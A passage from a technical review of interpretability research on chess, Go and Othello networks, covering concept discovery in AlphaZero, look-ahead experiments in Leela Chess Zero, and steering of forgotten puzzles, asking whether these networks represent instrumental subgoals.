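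AlphaZero's search provides the data. From a given position, Schut and colleagues take the line of play that the search prefers and a worse line that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of the rejected one. They look for the direction v with the smallest total weight such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

If the preferred line gains space at every step and the rejected line doesn't, a direction that represents space would satisfy this condition. Reversing the inequality finds directions for things that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

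A direction that tracked only the value estimate could also satisfy the condition, because the search prefers lines with high estimates. A later filter partly protects against this. Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it agreed more often with the final version on new examples. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A pure value direction would fit almost any position, so training on its examples should help about as much as training on random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a test of whether a concept was specific to AlphaZero's games removed 27.1% of the rest.

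Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

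A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is small and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to expect strange moves.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5 to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king. It then retreats the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted to put it right away. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better only because the pawn is on h6.

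White's plan came from AlphaZero's search, so it doesn't show that the network represented the weakened king as a subgoal, even though a chess teacher would call it one. The researchers also wrote the concept descriptions themselves, and they acknowledge that these may miss part of what a direction represents.

An earlier and longer version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes an intervention in which strengthening a concept's direction made AlphaZero's network better at puzzles that required that concept. The effect was larger for directions that fitted their labels better. This is evidence for the second test, but the experiment used themes that people had already labelled, so it leaves open whether the network uses the newly discovered directions, which are meant to correspond to the instrumental goals of AlphaZero's plans.

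The 2023 version also describes AlphaZero as giving less weight to material than people do, and more to space and piece activity. In one puzzle, AlphaZero is a pawn down and advances the pawns in front of its own king instead of trying to win the pawn back. This is consistent with the fifth test, but as with any sacrifice, an accurate value estimate could lead to the same moves.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied a related idea to an older Leela network. His sparse autoencoder has one set of features for what a better and a worse line have in common, c, and another for what distinguishes them, d. During training, it minimises

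‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

together with the usual reconstruction error. The first term pushes the common features to be equal in both lines. The second multiplies each distinguishing feature's activations in the two lines, so it penalises features that are active in both.

One of the features seems to concern safety. In one position, it was active on the king, a safe square for it and the path between them. If the feature stood for "the king will be safe there", it would be the kind of outcome that the first test requires. However, Poupart chose this example by hand and didn't change the feature to see whether the network would still move the king to safety.

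His checks on the features as a whole were also discouraging. He used a linear probe to predict from the distinguishing features whether a position came from the better or the worse line. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566, while random guessing on evenly divided examples would give 0.5. The score for the common features, which should have carried no such information, was 0.537. The autoencoder had therefore barely separated the two kinds of information, and the safety feature is at most a candidate for further tests.

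### The same concepts at different skill levels

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a network's use of a concept can change while its representation of that concept stays the same. The study examined Maia-2, which predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make in a given position. It selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for the weakest players and the best move for stronger ones.

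Linear probes for 172 concepts, including threats and king safety, were about 96% accurate on average. Their accuracy typically varied by about half a percentage point between player ratings. The network therefore represents a threat to the queen about equally well whether or not the move it predicts deals with it.

Jiao and colleagues then strengthened sparse features related to the relevant concepts. For players rated below 1200, the network then chose the best move 42.7% of the time, up from 14.4%, while steering random features raised the rate only to 16.3%. Retraining only the output layer raised the rate to 82.8%, so the activations for weak players contained most of the information needed to find the best move.

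The rating works somewhat like an input that specifies which game a network is playing. With the board and the parameters fixed, changing the rating changes how much a representation influences the move. The experiment shows that one network can represent a threat in the same way under different conditions but act on it only under some of them. It doesn't show that any concept's influence depends on a final goal, because the rating doesn't change which outcome counts as a win, and Maia-2 learned to copy human moves rather than to win.

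### Local rules in an Othello network

A network can also appear to understand a whole board by combining many narrow rules. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over lines of the opponent's discs. The player with more discs at the end wins. OthelloGPT is a small transformer whose only input is the list of moves so far. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal play. Its training did not reward winning, so it did not favor learning subgoals for winning.

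Probes can read the position of the discs from OthelloGPT's activations. A 2024 analysis found that the network updates the board using many local rules rather than one general rule. For example, one neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's disc". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it's wrong, later layers usually correct the error.

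Other neurons respond to particular arrangements of discs that make a move legal. The earlier researchers confirmed by intervention that these neurons help to predict legal moves, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). That paper searches for more of them automatically by fitting decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity.

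Leela Zero's separate features for ladders in different directions are similar to these rules. In chess, a collection of such rules could protect an attacked queen in most positions without any general representation of keeping it safe. The Othello results show that a probe can accurately detect a general property of the board even when the network relies on very narrow rules. Chess networks may work differently, because they gain a great deal from anticipating the opponent's replies, while predicting random legal moves in Othello requires no planning.

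### Motifs that describe the game

Press and Golubev's October 2026 study of chess and Go works from outside the networks. They asked language models to write short programs, called motifs, that answer a yes-or-no question about a position, such as whether the player to move has more material. They kept a motif if it was true at least one percentage point more often in favourable positions than in unfavourable ones and didn't largely duplicate an existing motif. Eight language models had 100 attempts each and together produced 192 motifs for chess.

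The method explains why one move is better than another by selecting motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the weaker one. Press and Golubev tested the motifs on new positions, including some in which the player chose the better move and then made a mistake. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.296 out of 1 with this method and 0.031 when asked for motifs directly. Low scores often came from motifs that described accidental details, such as a queen on a particular square.

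Some of the successful motifs resemble instrumental subgoals. One identifies positions in which the opponent's pieces must stay where they are to stop a pawn from promoting. Another, for Go, compares the two sides' threatened and defended groups. A player might well aim for either advantage, but the motifs describe which positions Stockfish and KataGo rate highly, not how the programs evaluate them. A network that relied on heuristics would produce the same motifs as one that pursued subgoals if both gave the same evaluations.

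The motifs could still provide new labels for probes, or new rules to compare with sparse features. For example, researchers could check whether a feature in Leela is active when the opponent's pieces are tied to defence, and then whether removing that feature makes the network less likely to keep those pieces tied down.

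## Experiments on look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A player who gives up a knight to open a line for a rook must somehow take the rook's later move into account. If a chess network pursued subgoals as means to winning, we would expect it to represent what comes after its next move and to use that information to choose the move. Experiments on look-ahead test for this, so they are the closest causal evidence on whether a chess network does anything as a means to an end.

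Jenner and colleagues carried out the main study in 2024, on Leela's network with search turned off. They claim only that the network sometimes represents later moves in the best line of play and uses them to choose its next move. They don't claim that it searches, which would involve comparing several lines. A network could look ahead without searching by examining one promising line and, if that line fails, choosing a safe-looking move without examining anything else.

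In Jenner and colleagues' puzzle with the knight sacrifice, White's knight moves to g6 and checks the king on h8. Black's pawn on h7 has to capture the knight, which opens the h column, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. They call the square where a piece lands the move's target square, which is g6 for the first two moves and h4 for the third.

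### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Leela may choose many of its moves by heuristics, so the researchers looked for positions where simple heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, in which the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. They then used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

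- The weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Before the researchers added the filter, their results were noisy and the effects were often small.

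Activation patching also requires a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it reduced Leela's probability for the original solution to below 10% but barely changed the weaker network's probability for that move. They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player to move, because Leela might then favor another move, such as taking a free queen. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. In the knight example, the change is on h6.

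The chosen boards therefore differ from the originals in a detail that changes Leela's output but has little effect on the weaker network's. If Leela used only the simplest heuristics, the detail should have had little effect on its output too.

### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

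In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, as expected, since it is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the first move's target square had the largest effect, because the policy head computes the move's score partly from that square. Neither fact explains why the third move's target square, h4 in the example, became unusually important in the middle layers, even though nothing has happened there yet.

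At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a probability of 50% to about 13%, or a probability of 90% to about 58%.

The researchers compared the third move's target square with the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. The average drop for these squares was only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the most influential square in each puzzle was chosen after the effects were measured. If the third move's target mattered only because it tends to lie in a busy part of the board, some other busy square should often have mattered as much.

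Individual puzzles vary a lot around the average. In an interview on episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect at all, while in others a small intervention reduces the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

### Attention heads between present and future moves

If Leela uses information about the rook's move to h4, that information has to reach g6, where the policy head scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. This head often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

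L12H12 has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. The entry linking the third move's target square to the first move's was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. When the researchers set only this entry to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is evidence that the connection matters, but only in a minority of puzzles, so Leela must often have other ways to solve them.

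The researchers also found heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. Of the network's 360 heads, they identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help determine what a piece would do after a future move. For example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the king's square, which a rook on h4 would attack.

To test this, they blocked the information that the heads for the piece making the third move carry from that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so that Leela could still represent the move. They used puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information from a random square, had little effect.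 The piece-movement heads probably also do many simpler jobs, and this experiment doesn't show how they combine their results.

Jenner and colleagues found much the same pattern when they measured effects on the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of on the choice of move, and L12H12 was about as important. The same information about the future therefore affects both the policy and the value estimate.

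### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's target square matters, but not what Leela represents there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the third move. The probe starts from the first move's target square, t, which it can get from Leela's own output, and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations for squares y and t, and U, V and c are learned in training. In the example, t is g6, and the probe is correct if it gives h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece moves from, which is d4. The form copies how L12H12 calculates attention from one square to another.

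The probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, so the information must come from Leela's training and not just from the probe. But a random network is an easy baseline. Any well-trained chess network probably represents which squares a rook can reach and which squares around the king are undefended, and these facts alone would help a probe guess a checkmating move. A probe on a weaker trained network would be a stricter control.

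The filtering also made high accuracy possible by selecting puzzles in which Leela finds the right moves and the opponent's reply is easy to predict. In these puzzles, the current position almost determines the third move. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary positions. In the discussion of his post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, where much of Leela's strength comes from making many good everyday decisions.

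Selecting puzzles that Leela solves might have exaggerated the findings, but it can't fully explain them, because Sandmann and colleagues found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by numbering each new target square in order and reusing the number when a square repeats. The knight example is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle all three squares differ, and in a 122 puzzle the player's second move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

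Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves, four of them the player's own, is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

L12H12 was most important in 112 puzzles. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. In longer lines, L12H12 responded to the 112 pattern wherever it occurred. For example, if the third and fourth moves landed on one square and the fifth on another, the head carried information from the fifth move's square back to earlier ones. This suggests that Leela can reuse the mechanism at different distances into the future. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another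 head in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines that didn't end in checkmate.

Cruz also examined whether Leela considers more than one line. From about four million Lichess puzzles, he found some 600 in which Leela favoured two first moves, A and B, about equally and predicted a clear continuation after each. Patching the square of the follow-up to B often made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching the square of the follow-up to A often made it more likely to choose B. The later move in each line therefore seems to count in favour of that line's first move. L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines separately, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

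These results come close to evidence of search, though the groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 each). In many of them, Leela also noticeably favored one of the two moves.

### Deeper layers at higher skill levels

If a network uses its deeper layers to look further ahead, stronger play should depend more on those layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied this in Maia-3, which, like Maia-2, takes a player's rating as an input. Litman could therefore change the skill level without changing the network's parameters.

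Maia-3 has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed each head in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

D = Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where m_ℓ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer ℓ. If the heads in layer 2 account for a total of 3 and those in layer 6 for a total of 1, then D is 3.

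As Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, D increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. Litman compares this with research in which human players planned further ahead as they became more skilled.

But his other results are evidence against longer look-ahead as the explanation for the shift. Quiet moves that attack nothing also came to depend on deeper layers, and so did blunders that leave a piece undefended, even though these blunders became less likely at higher ratings. Litman then measured how much further the solution to a puzzle shifted than the best other move in the same position. This extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for those in two and 0.12 for those in three, and the differences were within the margin of error. If the deeper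 layers were needed for longer lines, the longer checkmates should have shifted more. Sacrifices, which often pay off only several moves later, showed no clear extra shift.

Two deeper heads became much more important for knight attacks as the rating rose. One of them clearly follows the pattern of knight moves, so the added depth may serve more specialised calculations about the current board. Litman didn't test for representations of future moves, and Maia-3 learned from human games, so his results don't contradict those from Leela. They show, however, that the depth of the layers a network uses is a poor measure of how far it looks ahead.

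### The knight sacrifice as a stored pattern

In the online discussion of the study by Jenner and colleagues, a commenter called p.b. offered an explanation of the knight example that doesn't require look-ahead. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h column. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as positions where the sacrifice fails because a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 and block the check.

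A network that had stored this pattern would still need to determine whether the rook could safely land on h4. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt the network, and a probe might well identify h4 as the important square. P.b. argues that the study's methods can't distinguish such a network from one that looks ahead.

The puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't may require look-ahead, or they may just require more stored knowledge. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could store far more patterns and exceptions.

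Jenner replied that patterns and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. A network might learn the knight sacrifice for these exact squares, for its mirror image on the other side of the board, or for any piece that can be sacrificed on g6. The more general the pattern is, the more it resembles an algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and considers the attention heads his best evidence for mechanisms that work across many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to the same pattern at different points in a line supports this, but the head's dependence on particular patterns of squares suggests the mechanism is also fairly specialised. Cruz says his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

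The two explanations predict different behavior in unfamiliar combinations. A network that had never seen a bishop block this checkmate would probably still sacrifice the knight if it relied on stored patterns. If it looked ahead, it could represent the rook on h4, apply its general knowledge of how bishops block checks, and reject the sacrifice.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a related test on a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to copy Stockfish's best moves. The training data excluded all positions with extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as a third queen, and all positions in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network found the right first move in 67.7% of puzzles with these features, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. It did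 much worse on boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best.

The puzzle result rules out memorised positions, but not the kind of pattern p.b. describes. A checkmating pattern around the king usually works the same way with an extra queen elsewhere on the board. The failure with many knights is more informative, because each knight moves normally, so a general method of working out consequences should have done better. But that network may have learned less look-ahead than Leela, and nobody in these studies trained Leela with a particular pattern left out.

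### The missing reply

Jenner and colleagues found no sign that the target square of the opponent's reply was unusually important. If Leela works through the line move by move, it should also represent Black's reply, since the rook's move to h4 gives checkmate only because that reply moves the pawn off h7.

In the knight example, this would be hard to detect because the reply lands on g6, the same square as the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, mainly because the filter favoured sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues therefore also examined the puzzles where the squares differ. The reply's square still didn't stand out, and most of the other effects became weaker. For L12H12, removing the single entry now mattered less than removing all the others, so the main result no longer held.

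Cruz got the same result in longer lines. Probes could decode the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, but patching the target squares of those moves had no significant effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that the first move would remain good even if Leela lost its information about the best reply. Both explanations are plausible because the researchers chose puzzles with predictable replies. But the result is also consistent with Leela using the stored pattern, which requires a safe square for the rook but not a calculation of the position after Black's capture.

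### Is a future move a subgoal?

Even if Leela does look ahead, the move it represents in the knight example achieves the final goal rather than a subgoal, because the rook's move to h4 ends the game. The intermediate outcome is the open h column, which White gets by luring the pawn away from h7. A chess teacher might call opening the column the purpose of the sacrifice, but none of the experiments tested whether Leela represents that outcome.

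Longer lines have intermediate moves that could serve as steps towards a goal. In some of Cruz's five-move puzzles, the attention head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the third move's, as one would expect if the network chose the third move for the sake of the fifth. But a network that evaluated each line by its likely continuation would also need to connect those squares.

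Filan asked Jenner about a similar distinction. Leela might represent the checkmate as desirable and then look for a move that prepares it, or it might work out a good follow-up to each possible move and use that to score the move. Jenner said the experiments don't distinguish between the two. Only the first procedure involves anything like an aim of preparing the checkmate. In the second, the rook's future move only raises the score of the knight move, much as it raises the value head's estimate. Leela's policy head scores every move separately, which fits the second procedure well.

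An intervention that redirected Leela would be better evidence of an aim. If researchers added a representation of a different future move, a network that chose means to an end should switch to a move that prepares for that future move. Jenner told Filan that his team had no such result. Subtracting the direction found by the probe often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of similar size. The second of the five tests is whether the network uses the representation. The experiments give strong evidence that the information on h4 matters, but less evidence that it matters because it represents the rook's future move.

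Jenner also described an informal experiment on a few positions with two ways to start a checkmating sequence. When the researchers disrupted one of them, Leela's predicted result stayed high. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The network seemed to take into account that either route was enough to win. This is relevant to the fourth test, whether one representation can guide different means. But the experiment measured the value estimate, and an accurate estimate would show this pattern even if the network had no aim.

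The altered boards don't satisfy the fifth test, because they can't show how reliably Leela abandons a plan that has stopped helping. Leela does stop favouring the knight sacrifice when it no longer works, but the researchers selected those boards because its preference changed. One of Cruz's handmade puzzles shows that Leela can represent a winning line without following it. In that position, Leela has two ways to force checkmate and chooses neither, although L12H12 still attends weakly to the squares involved.

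The third test, whether an aim depends on the final goal, still can't be applied to Leela, for the same reasons it can't be applied to any ordinary chess network. Jenner acknowledged that the results wouldn't show whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning.

The puzzles also provide little evidence about the behaviour that makes chess networks seem to have subgoals. In all of them, the player to move already has an advantage, and most involve giving up material. A more direct test would use positions in which a player must save a queen now because it will deliver checkmate several moves later. Researchers could then make a small change elsewhere on the board that removes the future checkmate but leaves the queen under attack, and measure how much less Leela's preference for saving the queen depends on the square where it would have given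 mate.

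## Positions where safe play overrides a winning move

The last of the five tests is whether a network drops an aim that has stopped helping. A network that kept its king safe only in order to win would take a risk whenever the risk won by force, so chess puzzles in which a sacrifice wins and cautious moves lose suit this test well. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) mainly studied whether a network refines its answer smoothly from layer to layer. They found that Leela often ranks a puzzle's solution first in earlier layers and discards it in later ones. In a revised version from late 2026, they call these positions forgotten puzzles and argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides a win the network has already found.

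### Reading a move from each layer

The logit lens gives a ranking of moves for each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Skipping the later layers is harder in Leela than in most language models because each layer rescales the activations after adding to them, so activations taken from the middle of the network lack several rescalings that the policy head relies on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of the later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. Their method has no trained parts. Some other versions of the lens train a translation from each layer to match the final output, which would tend to hide the differences between earlier layers and the final output that define forgotten puzzles.

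A tournament between the layers showed that these rankings are real chess policies, though weak ones, even though Leela never plays from a middle layer. Layer 5 reached an Elo rating of 993, layer 10 1082, layer 12 1356 and layer 13 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network.

A middle layer's ranking of moves correlates little with the final ranking until about layer 12. Early layers tend to favour captures and checks, and because many puzzles begin with one, they sometimes rank the solution first by luck.

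### A checkmate that disappears

To collect forgotten puzzles, the researchers started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a much weaker network could solve, using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues. A puzzle counted as forgotten if the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could finish the combination. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filter produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

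The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those mates take the player only two moves.

In one of these short puzzles, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check, and Black gives checkmate on the next move. The table shows the probability of this move and the three most likely alternatives at several layers. The last column shows the value head's estimate of Black's chance of winning in the position after each move.

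| Black's move | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output | Chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |
| Rook moves to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 0.3% |

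The winning move falls from 88.3% to 5.8% in the last two layers, and the moves that replace it all lose.

### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Layer 0 already gives the queen's capture 45.7%, and a single layer is very unlikely to have computed a checkmate. If the middle layers favoured the capture only because it was a capture, the later layers would not be overriding a calculated win. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

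The effects were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the probability of the queen's capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of the four other look-ahead heads tested, which Cruz had identified, two showed a similar pattern and two had no visible effect.

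These experiments show that look-ahead contributes to whatever probability the solution still has. A further experiment tested whether layer 13 depends on look-ahead to rank the solution first. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed signs of look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the solution first. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head raised this to 44.4%. The control, cutting the strongest other connection in each of the two heads, removed the solution from first place in only 7.5%.

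So in many of these puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the right move first because of information about what would follow. The true share may be higher than 44.4%, because the information can take other routes through the network. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the layer may have ranked the solution first only because it ranked checks or captures highly. There is good evidence that Leela computes the win and then discards it in a substantial part of the 8,648 puzzles, but not in all of them.

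### Measuring each layer's preference for safety

To find out what the late layers favour instead, Sandmann and colleagues defined a layer's concept preference. Let c be one of Stockfish 8's handwritten scores, such as the safety of the player's own king, and let Δc(m) be the change in that score when the player makes move m. If π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to the move, its preference for the concept is

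Δc = Σ π(m)·Δc(m)

This is the average change in the score if the layer's probabilities decided the move. Suppose a player has three legal moves, with king safety measured in hundredths of a pawn:

| Move | Δc(m) | Probability at layer 10 | Probability in the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice that exposes the player's king | −40 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Exchange of queens | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| King move to a sheltered corner | +20 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

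At layer 10, the preference is 0.6 × (−40) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = −22. In the final output, it is −4 + 0 + 14 = 10. The later layers shift the preference towards king safety by about a third of a pawn.

The researchers calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The Elo rating roughly doubles over the same layers, so much of this caution is probably good chess. A preference that usually helps could come from a heuristic or a subgoal, and we can't determine which from an average over ordinary positions.

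The measure also doesn't show how Leela represents safety, because it uses only move probabilities and Stockfish's scores. In the example, the preference rises by 32 whether the network gives weight to king safety, avoids sacrifices in general, or has calculated that this sacrifice fails. Stockfish's scores also describe the board before the opponent replies to the move. The late shift therefore doesn't meet the first of the five tests, which requires a readable representation of the outcome.

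### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues next tested whether making Leela less cautious would bring the solutions back. They changed the activations h after a layer to

h′ = h + α·n·v

Here v is a vector of length 1, n is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. To find v, the researchers calculated how small changes in the activations would affect how strongly the final output favors a concept, and averaged the result over 10,000 positions from computer games. They then added the same change on all 64 squares.

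The most effective setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13. Its strength was α = −0.5, which is a large change, half as long as a typical activation. To avoid choosing and testing a setting on the same puzzles, the researchers repeatedly split a general set of 10,000 puzzles in half, chose the strength on one half, and measured the result on the other. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, much more than with random directions. When they also chose the concept and layer this way, they got the same combination in 180 of 200 splits.

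Across the general set, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles but no longer solved 129 that it had solved before. The researchers then applied the same setting to the separate set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 also in the general set, and recovered 71.7% of the rest.

This is good causal evidence that less cautious play is often enough to restore the solution, but weaker evidence that Leela was trying to counter opponent threats it represented internally. Sandmann and colleagues derived v from the network's own move probabilities, as the direction that most efficiently changes their balance of caution and risk. Steering along v should produce riskier moves in any network, however it represents danger. The result is informative because the riskier move was so often correct.

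Steering also solved puzzles where there was no earlier solution to restore. In the general set, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains came from the first group and about 240 from the second. In the second group, steering may have strengthened a solution that was already close to the top choice, or it may have favoured the kind of move that solves puzzles.

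One check addresses the second possibility. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so a general push towards such moves would recover many of them. The researchers measured how well each Stockfish concept distinguishes these moves from the other candidates. Concepts that distinguished them better were moderately better for steering. However, the two threat concepts and the exposure of the opponent's king had larger effects than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. The effect for the safety of Leela's own king was only slightly larger than predicted. The type of move therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

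The results of steering at layer 2 fit the override account better. Increasing the weight on exposing the opponent's king there raised the solve rate to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the solution's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds arose in the final layer. So even an early push towards aggression worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override.

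### Disagreement between the policy and value heads

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the solution than to the position after the move Leela prefers. The choice between a knight and a rook raised the possibility of such a mismatch. If Leela kept its pieces safe only when doing so improved its own estimate of the result, it should have preferred the solution in these puzzles. A heuristic for safe play could still influence the move even when the value head favors the solution.

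The comparison gives the value head an advantage, though, because it receives the board with the sacrifice already made. On the original puzzle position, the value head doesn't predict a win either.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzle, before the move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Solved puzzle, before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |

After the solution is played, the average chance of winning in forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. The two heads therefore agree when they receive the same board. Someone who thinks safety is an instrumental subgoal for Leela could reply that the network estimates in one pass that the attack doesn't win, so playing safe would still serve the final goal by that estimate.

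The value head's low estimate doesn't show whether Leela never found the win or found it and then favoured another move. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the probability of each move. In forgotten puzzles, Leela gives the solution an average probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%, so the solution contributes 12.8 percentage points. Adding the other moves gives 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The estimate is about what one would expect for a player who usually misses the solution, whatever the reason.

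If cutting a look-ahead connection in the look-ahead experiments removes the solution from first place at layer 13, information about the winning line must have reached that layer and influenced which move ranked first. In those puzzles, a cautious heuristic explains the safe move better than the possibility that the network missed the win and sensibly played safe.

### What training would have rewarded

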